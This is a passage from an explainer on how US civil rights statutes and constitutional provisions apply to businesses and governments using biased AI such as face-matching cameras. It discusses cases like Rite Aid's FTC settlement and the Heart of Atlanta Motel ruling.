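# How US civil rights law applies to private businesses and government bodies that use discriminatory AI

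## Why does it matter whether a private business or a government discriminates?

US civil rights law consists of the constitutional provisions and statutes that forbid discrimination on grounds such as race, sex, religion and disability. It developed gradually, from the amendments and statutes that followed the Civil War to the Civil Rights Act of 1964 and the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) of 1990, and it has never included a general ban on discrimination. Different rules apply to governments, employers, landlords, lenders, restaurants and organisations that take federal money. The characteristics on which these rules forbid discrimination, called protected traits, also differ.

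Most of these rules are older than the use of artificial intelligence (AI) to decide whom to admit, hire or lend to, but they still apply because they concern how an organisation treats people, whether a clerk or a program makes the decision. *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination* (Chien, Zink and Chen, 2025) examined 15 American legal actions over algorithms, in fields that included housing, employment and insurance. In any such case, a lawyer has to ask who used the system before asking how it works, because the Constitution restricts governments but mostly does not apply to private businesses.

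### The limits of the Constitution

The Equal Protection Clause of the Fourteenth Amendment, which took effect in 1868, forbids a state to deny any person the equal protection of its laws. "State" here includes cities, counties, police forces and public schools. The Fifth Amendment mentions only due process, but courts have read a guarantee of equal protection into it. According to Chan Robles' *Equal Protection of the Laws*, that guarantee limits federal action and not the conduct of private parties. Lawyers call anyone bound by these provisions a state actor, a term that covers government bodies and the occasional private party whose conduct the law attributes to government.

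Congress tried to go further with the Civil Rights Act of 1875, which promised people of every race equal access to inns, public transport and theatres, and punished violations with fines or imprisonment. Prosecutors charged the operators of an inn, two theatres and a railway car with turning Black customers away, and the Supreme Court heard the appeals together as the *Civil Rights Cases* (1883). The Court struck the Act down by eight votes to one, according to Teaching American History's *The Civil Rights Cases*.

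Justice Joseph Bradley, writing for the majority, relied on the wording of the Fourteenth Amendment, which is addressed to states. "Individual invasion of individual rights is not the subject matter of the amendment", he wrote. In his view, Congress could therefore provide remedies against discriminatory state laws and officials, but it could not regulate how private people dealt with one another. An innkeeper who refused a Black guest had committed, at most, a private wrong, and Bradley presumed that the guest could seek redress under state law. Many southern states soon required businesses to segregate instead. *The Customer Caste*, a California Law Review article on discrimination against customers, quotes a Birmingham ordinance that required restaurants to separate white and Black diners with a partition at least seven feet high.

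The Thirteenth Amendment, which abolished slavery, was a second possible basis for the 1875 Act because it applies to private persons as well as states. Bradley agreed that Congress could legislate directly against slavery and its lingering "badges and incidents", but denied that being refused a room was one of them. Justice John Marshall Harlan, the only dissenter, disagreed on both amendments. In the extracts in the National Constitution Center's *The Civil Rights Cases*, he argued that railway companies, innkeepers and theatre managers were agents of the state for this purpose, because they owed duties to the public and the state could regulate how they performed them.

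Harlan's view of the Fourteenth Amendment never became law. Heritage Foundation's *State Action* explains that the Court reaffirmed the 1883 holding in *United States v. Morrison* (2000), when it struck down a federal provision that had let victims of gender-motivated violence sue. So a privately owned restaurant that uses biased software does not violate the Equal Protection Clause by doing so.

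The Thirteenth Amendment argument did better in the long run. The Civil Rights Act of 1866 had given everyone the same right to make contracts "as is enjoyed by white citizens", and those words are now in Section 1981 of the federal civil rights code. In *Jones v. Alfred H. Mayer Co.* (1968), the Supreme Court held that the Thirteenth Amendment allowed Congress to forbid racial discrimination by private sellers of property. In *Runyon v. McCrary* (1976), it applied Section 1981 to private schools that refused Black pupils. Because of these rulings, the 1866 law applies today to private businesses such as a clothing shop.

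### Reaching private businesses through commerce

In 1964 Congress relied mainly on a different power, its power to regulate commerce among the states. Title II of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 ("Title II" below, as distinct from the disability statute's "ADA Title II") guarantees customers equal enjoyment of places of public accommodation. A public accommodation is generally a business open to the public that a statute forbids to discriminate among its customers, and the list of covered businesses varies by statute. According to U.S. Code's *Public Accommodations* (2023), Title II covers a listed business if its operations affect commerce or if state action supports its discrimination. Two business owners challenged the law within months, and the Supreme Court ruled against both on 14 December 1964.

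The 216-room Heart of Atlanta Motel refused Black guests, and its owner went to court to keep that policy. The motel had clear ties to interstate commerce. It was easy to reach from interstate highways 75 and 85, advertised in national magazines and took convention business from outside Georgia, and about 75% of its registered guests came from other states. The owner argued that Congress had exceeded its commerce power, had taken his liberty and property by denying him the choice of his customers, and had subjected him to involuntary servitude.

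Justice Tom Clark, in an opinion for the Court reproduced by FindLaw, asked whether Congress could rationally conclude that motels affected interstate trade when they turned Black guests away, and whether it had chosen a reasonable and appropriate remedy. On the first question, evidence from congressional hearings showed that Black travellers had to go great distances to find a bed or ask friends to put them up. These difficulties were so common that a special guidebook listed the places that would take them. The head of the Federal Aviation Agency told Congress that he believed the shortage of desegregated lodging was holding back air travel. Congress could use its power to remove a burden on trade even though it was also attacking a moral wrong. The 1883 decision did not prevent this, because the 1875 Act had covered inns and theatres whether or not they had any connection to interstate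 commerce, and the earlier Court had not fully considered the commerce power.

*Katzenbach v. McClung* was a harder case. It concerned Ollie's Barbecue, a family-owned restaurant in Birmingham with 220 seats, eleven blocks from an interstate highway. Since opening in 1927, the restaurant had refused to let Black customers eat in its dining room, though it sold them takeaway food. Nobody claimed that interstate travellers ate there, and the link to interstate commerce was the meat it bought. Of the roughly $150,000 the restaurant had spent on food in the previous year, $69,683 (46%) went on meat that a local supplier had obtained from outside Alabama.

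A lower court had found no demonstrable connection between where the meat came from and whom the restaurant served. The Supreme Court (opinion also on FindLaw) found a connection in the combined effect of many such restaurants. Clark conceded that one restaurant's purchases were trivial. But testimony to Congress indicated that Black customers spent less on eating out where discrimination was widespread, even after allowing for income, so restaurants in those areas sold less food and bought less from other states. Discrimination also discouraged travel, "for one can hardly travel without eating". The Court accepted Congress's presumption that every restaurant meeting its criteria affected commerce, despite the owners' complaint that this required no proof in individual cases.

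Under Title II, a customer who challenges an AI system at a restaurant door need not show that the camera or the refusal affected interstate trade. It is enough that the restaurant serves travellers from other states or gets a substantial part of its food from outside the state. But Title II covers only the types of business it lists, which include hotels, restaurants, petrol stations and places of entertainment. Ordinary shops are not on the list and usually fall outside the law unless they contain a listed business, such as a café.

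### Conditions on federal money

Congress can also attach conditions to the money it spends. Title VI of the 1964 Act, printed in U.S. Code's *Federally Assisted Programs* (2022), forbids discrimination based on race, colour or national origin in any programme or activity that receives federal financial assistance. A public or private organisation that takes this assistance is called a recipient and accepts this duty. Section 602, in U.S. Congress' *Civil Rights Act of 1964* (1964), describes the assistance as grants, loans and contracts other than those of insurance or guaranty, and directs each agency that provides it to make rules for recipients.

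Title II applies to a motel whether or not its owner deals with the federal government, whereas Title VI applies only to organisations that receive federal money. Two private clinics that use the same reception software can therefore have different legal duties if only one accepts federal funds.

### Intentional discrimination and disparate impact

Knowing which rule applies settles only part of a case, because the rules do not all forbid the same thing. Intentional discrimination, which lawyers also call disparate treatment, means treating someone worse because of a protected trait. Among the cases that Chien and colleagues collected is one against iTutor, in which the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) alleged that recruiting software automatically rejected women over 55 and men over 60. If a company sets an age limit in its software, the intention is there in the settings.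 (Age discrimination at work has a statute of its own.)

Disparate impact means that a neutral rule or tool disproportionately harms one group without adequate justification, regardless of intent. In another case from the same collection, Massachusetts rental applicants sued SafeRent, a company that scores prospective tenants. They alleged that its scores disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants who used housing vouchers. Their claim did not depend on showing that SafeRent intended to harm them. Both cases ended in settlements.

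A gap between groups does not by itself prove disparate impact. Chien and colleagues criticise computer scientists for treating unequal outcomes as if they were the legal test, when courts also ask, in a three-step inquiry, whether the practice is sufficiently justified and whether a less harmful alternative would serve the same purpose. Intent is also hard to apply to software, which has no motives, so a court has to look for them in the people who built it, bought it or kept it running after they learned what it did. When a system makes more mistakes about one group than another and nobody wanted that, a rule that requires intent may leave the victim without a remedy.

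### Eight rules compared

The table sets out the main federal rules. "Disputed" marks a point on which courts, agencies or litigants now disagree.

| Rule | Whom it binds | Traits it protects | Must the claimant prove intent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal Protection Clause | State and local government; the Fifth Amendment adds the federal government | No list in the text; courts are strictest about race | Yes. Disputed: whether the claimant must also show disproportionate harm |
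| Title II (public accommodations) | Hotels, restaurants, places of entertainment and other listed businesses | Race, colour, religion, national origin | Disputed |
| Title VI (federal money) | Recipients, public or private | Race, colour, national origin | Yes in private suits. Disputed: whether agencies may forbid unintended effects |
| Title VII (employment) | Employers with 15 or more staff, employment agencies, unions | Race, colour, religion, sex, national origin | No. Disputed since June 2026 |
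| Section 1981 (contracts) | Anyone who makes or refuses a contract, including private businesses | Race, which courts read to include ancestry | Yes |
| Fair Housing Act | Sellers, landlords, mortgage lenders and others in housing | Race, colour, religion, sex, national origin, familial status, disability | No. Disputed: how far liability for effects extends |
| Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Lenders and other creditors | Race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status, age and some others | Disputed |
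| ADA | Employers, state and local government, businesses open to the public | Disability | Not always: failing to make a reasonable adjustment can be enough |

Title VII has had disparate impact liability since *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), and Congress wrote the doctrine into the statute in 1991 (JURIST, *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC 'disparate impact' policies*, 2026). On 9 June 2026, in response to a question from the chair of the EEOC, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which advises the executive branch, argued that those provisions are unconstitutional as currently interpreted. The opinion is not a court ruling. It leaves Title VII's text unchanged, and workers can still sue (Zheliabovskii, *DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional*, 2026). The law professors Pauline Kim and Olatunde Johnson have since published a reply contending that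 the office misdescribed how the doctrine works (Legal Theory Blog, *Kim & Johnson on the Constitutionality of Disparate Impact*, 2026).

The Supreme Court confirmed in 2015 that disparate impact liability applies in housing, according to NCSHA, which represents state housing finance agencies. In January 2026 the federal housing department, HUD (2026), proposed deleting its disparate impact rules and leaving the question to the courts. The law on credit is less settled. According to Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB's Final Rule* (2026), the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued a final rule in April under which it will no longer use disparate impact to enforce the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The rule's effective date was 21 July 2026, and a pending suit in Washington asks a federal court to throw it out, according to NCLC, a consumer law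 organisation.

Federal funding rules have moved the same way. In December 2025 the Justice Department rescinded the disparate impact provisions in its Title VI regulations, according to the National Apartment Association's *Federal Regulatory Changes Seek to Limit Disparate Impact Liability* (2026), and HUD has proposed to do the same. Private claimants lose little, because the Supreme Court had already limited their Title VI suits to intentional discrimination in *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001).

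The doubt over Title II is older and comes from its wording. The Attorney General may sue over a pattern of resistance that is "intended to deny" people their rights. The section on suits by customers has no such phrase, and Title II does not specify whether unintended effects are enough. *The Customer Caste* reports that courts have borrowed a test for intentional discrimination from employment law.

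The Supreme Court held in *Washington v. Davis* (1976) that a government policy does not violate equal protection merely because it disproportionately affects one race. It has not settled whether people who allege that a neutral policy targeted them must also prove that it harmed them disproportionately. Balingit (2026), in *Supreme Court to hear case on race in middle school admissions*, reports that in October the Court agreed to hear a case raising this question from Montgomery County, Maryland. Parents there say the school district designed a race-neutral admissions policy to disadvantage Asian American children. Lower courts dismissed the suit because those children were not underrepresented among admitted pupils compared with applicants. If the Court does not require proof of disproportionate harm, a city that deliberately tuned an algorithm against one group could face a claim even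 if the overall results looked balanced.

### One product at four doors

Suppose a company (the vendor) sells face-matching software to other organisations (the users). A camera at an entrance compares each visitor with a watchlist of people who have caused trouble before, and a guard turns away anyone the software matches. The software wrongly flags Black visitors more often than white ones. Nobody at the vendor or the users wanted this, and none of them gave the software any information about race.

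The example is invented but realistic. The Federal Trade Commission alleged that face recognition at the pharmacy chain Rite Aid wrongly identified customers as shoplifters, and that false matches were especially likely for Black, Latino, Asian and female shoppers. The Commission brought the case under consumer protection law and settled it.

Different laws apply to the same product, with the same settings and error rates, depending on where it is installed. At the entrance to a restaurant, Title II applies because it names restaurants. Title II does not cover a clothing shop with no café inside, so a customer there must turn to Section 1981, which requires intent. A private hospital that takes federal money is subject to Title VI. At the entrance to a city building, the Equal Protection Clause applies, and Title VI may also apply if the city department inside receives federal funds.

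None of the four is clearly liable to a Black visitor whom the guard wrongly sends away if the visitor can prove only the difference in error rates. The shop, the hospital and the city can each argue that a private claimant has to prove intent, and the restaurant can argue that courts have usually required it too. A tenant or job applicant rejected because of the same faulty matches would have a stronger claim, because the housing and employment statutes still allow claims over unintended effects.

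## When is a restaurant, inn or shop liable for how its AI treats customers?

Three federal statutes matter most to a private business that serves the public. Title II prohibits certain kinds of businesses from discriminating against customers on four grounds. Section 1981 covers almost every seller but prohibits only racial discrimination. Title III of the Americans with Disabilities Act ("ADA Title III") protects disabled customers, and it is the only one of the three that clearly lets a customer win without proving intent to discriminate.

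### Which businesses Title II covers

Title II's list of covered places in the U.S. Code starts with lodging, meaning any inn, hotel, motel or similar place that takes transient guests. It excludes a building with five or fewer rooms to rent if the owner lives there. Someone who rents out three rooms in her own house could therefore use a guest-screening app that rejected Black travellers without breaking Title II, though Section 1981 has no such exception.

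Title II also covers restaurants, cafeterias, lunch counters and other places that mainly sell food to eat on the premises, as well as petrol stations. The last category covers cinemas, theatres, concert halls, sports arenas, stadiums and any "other place of exhibition or entertainment". Courts have had to decide what that final phrase includes. Suja Thomas, a law professor at the University of Illinois, surveyed more than fifty years of case law in *The Customer Caste* and found that courts had counted a women's health club and a poolroom, but not a salon. Title II does not cover banks or aeroplanes.

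Title II also covers a business that is inside a listed business, or has one inside it, if it holds itself out as serving that business's customers. For example, Title II covers a barber in a hotel but not one on the high street. Courts have applied it to Wal-Mart stores that contain a Subway sandwich shop and to supermarkets with a Starbucks. A retail chain that uses the same AI camera system in all its branches could therefore be subject to Title II only in those with somewhere to eat.

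Congress deliberately left ordinary shops out. Thomas traces this decision through the drafts of the 1964 bill. The first draft included a finding that discrimination by retail stores had kept minorities from shopping there, but the next dropped the findings and left shops out. Several House members contrasted restaurants and hotels, which turned Black customers away, with supermarkets and department stores, which welcomed their business. A face-matching system that turns people away at a shop door creates the kind of exclusion that Congress was attacking, in a place where Congress thought the law was unnecessary.

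Private clubs are exempt if they are "not in fact open to the public", which depends on how they operate. A club loses the exemption to the extent that it opens its facilities to customers of a covered business, such as guests of a neighbouring hotel.

Title II's four protected traits do not include sex, age or disability. If a nightclub used a camera to estimate the age and sex of people in the queue and admitted young women first, nobody would have a Title II claim on those grounds, although state law might help them.

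### What a customer can win under Title II

A customer who sues under Title II can ask for an injunction, a court order to stop the discrimination, but the court cannot award damages. The court may make the losing side pay the winner's reasonable legal fees. It can also appoint a lawyer for the customer and waive the costs of starting the case.

In a state with its own law against the discrimination and an authority to enforce it, the customer has to notify that authority in writing and wait thirty days before suing. Thomas found that courts dismiss cases when the customer skipped this step. In a state with no such law, the court may send the dispute to a federal conciliation service for up to 120 days.

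Injunctions are also hard to get, because the customer must show that the business is likely to harm her again. In one case Thomas describes, a court accepted that there was evidence that a bowling alley had used its dress code against Black people, but refused an injunction because the plaintiffs had not shown that they were likely to be treated the same way there again. In another, a restaurant's written policy against discrimination counted in its favour.

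AI may make this part of a case easier. A rude waiter might be off duty next time, but software that has confused a visitor with someone on a watchlist will probably do so again while the same photograph is on the list. The business could respond by deleting the photograph and arguing that the court has nothing left to stop.

The Attorney General can sue over a pattern or practice of resistance to Title II rights, but this too leads to court orders, not damages. In 2025 the Justice Department used this power to sue a coffee house in Oakland, California, over its treatment of Jewish customers, according to the National Law Review's *Discrimination in Places of Public Accommodation* (2025). One customer, who had worn a hat with a Star of David, was allegedly asked whether he was a Zionist and then told to leave. The coffee house argued that two isolated incidents did not make a pattern, and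 its motion to dismiss was still pending that September. The department also settled with a hotel in Orlando, Florida, that had cancelled an Arab American organisation's event. The hotel agreed to adopt a written policy, train its staff and report on its compliance.

Neither case concerned AI. A pattern would be easier to prove from a system that applies one rule to every visitor than from two conversations in a café, but the Attorney General would still have to show that the pattern was intended to deny people their rights.

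### Section 1981 and the right to make a contract

Section 1981 avoids several of these difficulties. It isn't limited to listed types of business, has no minimum size and doesn't require notice. It applies wherever a customer could make a contract, including by buying a shirt. The Congressional Research Service's *42 U.S.C. § 1981’s Contract Clause* (2023) explains that courts can grant injunctions, compensation and, in some circumstances, punitive damages. Both white and Black people can sue, as can people who suffer discrimination because of their ancestry, such as Arab ancestry. The law doesn't cover discrimination based only on religion or country of birth.

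In exchange, the claimant has to prove more about why the business acted. The discrimination must be intentional, and since *Comcast Corp. v. National Association of African American-Owned Media* (2020), the claimant must also show that race was a "but-for" cause of the loss, meaning that the loss would not have happened if race had played no part.

That case began when Comcast, a cable television company, declined to carry seven channels owned by the Black entrepreneur Byron Allen. Comcast cited low demand, limited bandwidth and a preference for news and sport. Allen's company said these were excuses and sued for billions of dollars. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, let the case continue, holding that race need only have played "some role" in the decision. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. Justice Neil Gorsuch's opinion, reproduced by FindLaw, based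 the stricter test on the statute's promise of the "same right" that white citizens enjoy. Under that test, a court must ask what would have happened if the claimant had been white. If Comcast would also have refused a white owner, Allen had received the same right.

The same question can be asked about a false face match. If the software wrongly flags Black visitors four times as often as white visitors in the same conditions, three out of four false matches among Black visitors would not have occurred at the white error rate. A Black visitor who was falsely matched could therefore argue that she would probably have walked in unchallenged had she been white. But this argument addresses only causation. Section 1981 also requires intent, and the argument provides no evidence that anyone at the business intended the result.

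The Court also left open whether Section 1981 protects the steps leading to a contract or only the outcome, meaning whether the parties end up with one. Comcast argued that it protects only the outcome. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg wrote separately to reject that reading, under which a lender could ask white borrowers for one reference and Black borrowers for five. On her view, a shop that deliberately made only Black customers pass an automated face scan before buying would violate Section 1981 even if every customer passed.

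### What courts have let businesses do

Many courts have read both statutes narrowly. Thomas concludes that most of them find no violation if the business admits or serves the customer, however badly it treats them otherwise.

For shops, courts start from contract law and have held that the contractual relationship begins when a customer decides to buy something and ends with the purchase. In one case, an Office Max clerk called the police on two Black men who had just come in, and officers made them show identification. The appeals court called the episode humiliating but dismissed the case because the men could still have bought what they wanted. A Radio Shack employee followed a Black customer around the shop, and the police later wrongly accused him of shoplifting, but he lost because he had already completed his purchase when they accused him. In a Kansas case, mall guards followed a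 Black woman, handcuffed her and banned her for a year, but the court dismissed her claim because she had not identified a particular purchase that the guards had prevented.

Restaurants have benefited from similar reasoning. Black customers at a Pizza Hut in North Carolina alleged that staff seated and served white customers first and left them to find their own menus. They did eventually get a pizza, so the court found no violation of Section 1981 or of Title II. (Some courts take a broader view of restaurants and allow claims for poor service.)

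The second obstacle is a test that courts borrowed from employment cases. A customer without direct evidence of intent normally has to show that the business refused her a service that it provided to similar people of another race. The business then offers a legitimate reason, which is easy to do, and the customer must prove that the reason is a pretext. Black customers who were refused service at an Applebee's lost at the comparison stage because they could not point to white customers who had been served despite the same alleged history of rudeness and unpaid bills. Others have failed to prove pretext. A Waffle House waitress refused to serve a Black group at a table that she said was reserved, called them "you people", and later served a group of white motorcyclists that included her father. The court accepted the reservation as the reason for the refusal.

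An alert from a face-matching system easily counts as a legitimate reason under this test. The guard can say that he acted on the alert and would have done the same to anyone. If he turns away everyone the software flags, a Black visitor will struggle to find a white visitor whom he treated better. Her chances improve if the records show that guards checked the photograph before stopping white visitors but stopped Black visitors immediately. The business may also argue that whoever decided to exclude her did not know her race. American Airlines succeeded with a similar argument after removing a passenger who looked Middle Eastern. A jury found discrimination, but the appeals court overturned the verdict, giving weight to the decision-makers' statement that they had not known his perceived race.

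Most claims that survive involve customers whom a business threw out or refused to serve. Courts let cases proceed against a restaurant that ejected Black customers after they complained of discrimination, where white customers backed up their account, and against a supermarket that refused to sell anything to a Black man and had him arrested for theft. So the legal risk of an AI security system depends heavily on what staff do after an alert. Under these decisions, it is usually lawful for staff to follow a customer around the shop, but turning that customer away may be unlawful.

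Thomas thinks that the courts have misread the law. Title II promises "full and equal enjoyment" of services, privileges and advantages, which suggests more than admission. She accepts that the debates in Congress focused on access, but says this was because most of the businesses in question did not let Black people in at all. One appeals court defended its narrow reading by saying that it was interpreting a statute and did not consider any level of discrimination acceptable. Her textual argument is strong, but a business deciding how to use its cameras has to deal with the existing case law.

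### Unintended effects under Title II

A customer who could rely on disparate impact would not need to prove that a guard or manager intended to discriminate. In *Hardie v. NCAA* (2017), the Ninth Circuit was asked whether Title II allows disparate-impact claims but did not decide the question.

The National Collegiate Athletic Association (NCAA), which runs American college sport, certifies the youth tournaments that college recruiters may attend. In 2011 it barred anyone with a felony conviction from coaching at them. Dominic Hardie, a Black basketball coach with a 2001 conviction for possessing cocaine, had coached under the earlier rules, which excluded people with non-violent convictions for only seven years. Under the new rule he could watch his team at a San Diego tournament but not coach it. He argued that the ban fell disproportionately on Black coaches, and a survey of 541 applicants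 supported his claim. Black applicants made up 46.5% of those approved and 80.1% of those rejected for a felony.

The trial court held that Title II does not cover disparate impact. The NCAA chose not to defend that holding on appeal, and the majority assumed for the sake of argument that Title II allows such claims. It then applied the usual three-step test. Hardie's figures were enough to show that the ban caused a racial disparity. The NCAA had a legitimate purpose in protecting children and the integrity of recruitment. Hardie then had to identify a less discriminatory alternative. Under the court's version of the test, the alternative had to reduce the disparity and be as effective as the ban, taking cost into account.

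He first suggested returning to the old rules. The court rejected this because he had not shown that they controlled risk equally well, even though nobody had documented a safety incident in the years when they applied. He also suggested assessing each applicant individually, but this failed because none of his experts had estimated how it would affect the racial gap.

Judge David Faber would have gone further and held that Title II requires intent. He thought that disparate impact liability pushes businesses towards racial quotas, and that courts should not read it into a statute unless Congress has clearly provided for it. Other courts are divided. The Ninth Circuit cited two decisions as accepting disparate impact claims under Title II, a 1974 appeals decision about a swimming club and a 1998 trial court decision about a pizza company, and cited decisions from 1999 and 2002 as rejecting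 them. Several other courts had avoided the question. No later appellate ruling appears to have resolved it.

Even in a court that allowed the claim, *Hardie* suggests that a customer would need more than evidence of error rates. She could propose a stricter setting, under which the software reports a match only when two faces are very similar. The restaurant would reply that this setting is less effective because it misses more real troublemakers. A stricter setting can also narrow the racial gap by one measure and widen it by another. If it cut false alerts from 40 to 30 per 10,000 Black visitors and from 10 to 5 per 10,000 white visitors, the difference between the groups would shrink from 30 to 25, but Black visitors would go from four times to six times as likely as white visitors to be wrongly flagged. The judges in *Hardie* did not say which measure counts.

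A better proposal might be to have the guard compare the two photographs before sending anyone away. This takes a few seconds and should let few real matches through. She would still need evidence that it narrowed the gap, since guards can also make more mistakes with some faces than with others.

### Disabled customers

ADA Title III uses the same phrase as Title II of the Civil Rights Act, "full and equal enjoyment", but Thomas notes that courts have read it more generously in disability cases. Title III also covers more businesses. The ADA's list in the U.S. Code includes bars, clothing shops, supermarkets, banks and hospitals, though it keeps the exception for small owner-occupied guesthouses.

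A business can violate the statute without any hostility towards disabled people. The Congressional Research Service's *What Is Disparate-Impact Discrimination?* notes that the statute bans criteria that "have the effect of discrimination on the basis of disability". A business must also make reasonable changes to its policies and practices when a disabled customer needs such changes, unless they would fundamentally alter what it offers. It must provide communication aids, such as a way for a blind customer to find out what is on the menu, unless this would be an undue burden.

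In *Karczewski v. DCH Mission Valley LLC* (2017), a car dealer had refused to fit temporary hand controls so that a disabled customer could test-drive a car. The trial court dismissed the customer's claim, but the Ninth Circuit revived it, holding that such a refusal could count as a failure to make a reasonable modification. The customer did not have to allege that the dealer disliked disabled people.

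Suppose a burger restaurant replaces its counter staff with a voice assistant, which repeatedly cuts off a customer with a severe stammer. He asks an employee to take his order, but the manager refuses because the branch accepts orders only through the machine. The manager has refused to modify a policy, and the restaurant would struggle to argue that writing down one order fundamentally alters its service. A blind customer facing a touchscreen with no audio would have a similar claim. The restaurant would be in a much stronger position if it kept a staffed till with the same menu and prices. Customers could still argue that their enjoyment was not "equal" if they had to wait far longer at the till or could not get the discounts offered on the screen.

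Identity checks raise the same issue. A bar might use a face scan that requires customers to blink and turn their heads, and compares their faces with their identity cards. Someone with facial paralysis may be unable to pass. The scan would be a criterion that screens out a disabled person, and the bar would have to show that it is necessary. This would be difficult if staff could look at the card instead.

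Private claimants under Title III of the ADA, like those under Title II of the Civil Rights Act, can get an injunction and legal fees but not damages. The Justice Department can ask a court for damages on their behalf, and for civil penalties. Whether Title III applies to websites and apps is disputed.

### The skating rink

In July 2021 a mother dropped her daughter, Lamya Robinson, off at a roller skating rink in Livonia, Michigan. Staff scanned the girl's face and told her she was banned for taking part in a brawl there in March, though she had never been to the rink before. They made her leave, and she was alone outside until a cousin came to find her. FOX 2's *Black teen kicked out of skating rink* reports that the software had given "a 97 percent match". The rink said its staff had relied on this figure and not on the thumbnail photographs, and it apologised "if there was a mistake".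 Her mother called it racial profiling, and her parents said they were considering legal action.

A rink is probably a place of entertainment under Title II. In a 1969 case that the Ninth Circuit cited in *Hardie*, the Supreme Court held that Title II protects people who take part in a sport as well as those who watch. The rink would also need some link to interstate commerce, which a snack bar could supply. And the rink refused to let Robinson in, which goes beyond poor service.

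Intent would have been hard to prove. The rink said its staff had trusted the software's match score. That was careless, since the score measures the similarity the software calculates between two images, not the probability that they show the same person. But carelessness is not the same as treating someone worse because she is Black. Her lawyers would have needed more, such as evidence that staff looked at the photographs when the software flagged a white teenager. Section 1981 would have offered her damages but also required proof of intent, and an injunction under either statute would have done little for her once the rink lifted the ban.

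### Rite Aid

Much more is known about the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, because the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) investigated it. The company used face recognition in hundreds of stores between 2012 and 2020. According to the FTC, Rite Aid told security staff to add as many people as possible to its watchlist, which grew to tens of thousands of entries, many with blurred photographs from security cameras or employees' phones. When the software reported a match, the most common instruction to staff was to approach the person, ask them to leave and call the police if they refused.

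The matches were often implausible. In one five-day period, the system reported the same person more than 900 times, in over 130 stores from New York to Seattle. A photograph added by staff in the Bronx produced more than 1,000 alerts over the following months, 99% of them from around Los Angeles. The first vendor's terms had disclaimed any responsibility for misidentification, and the FTC alleged that Rite Aid did not ask whether anyone had tested the product for accuracy.

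In its complaint, the FTC also alleged that false matches were more likely in stores in mainly Black and Asian areas than in mainly white ones, and that Rite Aid had installed the technology more often in the mainly Black and Asian areas. According to a passage of the complaint quoted by the digital rights group EFF, about 80% of all Rite Aid stores were in areas where white people were the largest group, but about 60% of the stores with face recognition were in areas where they were not. *FTC Bans Rite Aid From Using AI Facial Recognition*, a page by the law firm Manatt, recounts an alert that matched a Black woman to a photograph of someone employees described as "a white lady with blonde hair". Employees called the police and asked the woman to leave before they realised the mistake.

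Because the FTC relied on consumer protection law, it only had to allege that Rite Aid had not taken reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm. It could use the racial disparity as evidence of how serious the harm was, without proving that Rite Aid intended it. Rite Aid agreed not to use face recognition for security for five years, and to delete the photographs and any algorithms developed from them. If Rite Aid uses such a system again, it must test the system, tell people when it adds them to a watchlist and investigate their complaints. The company said it "fundamentally" disagreed with the allegations, according to ABC7's *Rite Aid banned from use of facial recognition in stores*. The terms the FTC announced did not include compensation for the people whom staff had wrongly accused.

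Those customers would have had mixed prospects if they had sued on their own. A pharmacy is a shop, so Title II would not apply unless it had a lunch counter or something similar. Most customers whom staff followed or falsely accused would have lost under Section 1981, on the reasoning in the Office Max and Radio Shack cases. Customers who had to leave without their medicine could have shown that they lost a purchase, but they would still have had to prove discriminatory intent. Rite Aid's choice of stores might have helped them prove it, though the company could have answered that it chose by theft rates or by city, and many of the stores were in large urban areas. The woman whom staff confused with a blonde white customer perhaps had the best evidence, because a glance at the photograph should have shown staff that she was a different person.

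### Customer cases since Rite Aid

Retailers have continued to use the technology. The OECD's *Wegmans' Use of AI Facial Recognition in Stores* (2026) describes how the supermarket chain Wegmans and other American retailers use it to look for "persons of interest", partly with data from law enforcement, and mentions wrongful accusations. But the recent lawsuits have mostly not relied on civil rights law. PetaPixel's *Home Depot Sued for ‘Secretly’ Using Facial Recognition Technology on Self-Checkout Cameras* (2025) reports that a regular Home Depot customer filed a proposed class action in August 2025, alleging that the company's self-checkout cameras had scanned his face without permission. A claim like this does not depend on race or intent, and even a customer whom the software identifies correctly can bring one.

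A 2024 suit shows another limit of discrimination law. A man named Murphy sued Macy's and the owner of Sunglass Hut for $10 million, saying that a false face match led to his arrest and that inmates attacked him in jail. Biometric Update's *Latest false arrest involving facial recognition in US sure to fuel backlash* notes that Murphy is white, whereas the people wrongly arrested in half a dozen earlier American cases were Black. Section 1981 protects white people too, but only against discrimination. If the software harms someone for reasons unrelated to race, even severely, that person has to rely on other law, such as negligence.

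### The restaurant and the clothing shop

In the running example, the restaurant's guard refuses to let a Black visitor in after a false match. Under Title II, she can ask a court to order the restaurant to remove the photograph that caused the match or have a person check each alert. She must first notify the state authority, if there is one. She can also seek damages under Section 1981. Both claims will probably fail if her only evidence is the difference in error rates, unless she is in a court that accepts disparate impact under Title II and can show that checking the photographs would work as well and reduce that difference. Evidence about the guards would help her more. If they let white visitors in after a quick look at the screen but do not do the same for her, she has the comparison that courts usually require.

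The visitor to the clothing shop can rely only on Section 1981, so error rates alone will not be enough in any court. She also has to show that she came to buy something, which is easier if she was collecting an order than if she was browsing. The shop could reduce its legal risk by letting her in and having the guard follow her, since most courts would then see no interference with a contract. If the shop opened a café, Title II would normally apply as well. She would gain no new remedies, since Section 1981 already allows injunctions and damages, but in some courts she could make an argument based on unintended effects.

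## Are online services and chatbots public accommodations?

Title II probably does not cover a business that exists only online, and ADA Title III covers one only in some parts of the country. Both statutes protect the customers of a "place" of public accommodation. Congress used that word in 1964 and again in 1990, when few people had used the internet. Some states and the District of Columbia have broader laws. In the District, a civil rights group is suing Meta over the algorithm that distributes its advertisements.

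### The word "place" in Title II

In *Noah v. AOL Time Warner, Inc.*, Ellis (2003), a federal judge in Virginia, had to decide whether an online chat room was a place of entertainment. Saad Noah, a Muslim subscriber to the internet provider AOL, had complained for two and a half years about members who abused Muslims in chat rooms devoted to Islam and the Koran. He said AOL did nothing, although it stopped similar abuse in rooms for other faiths.

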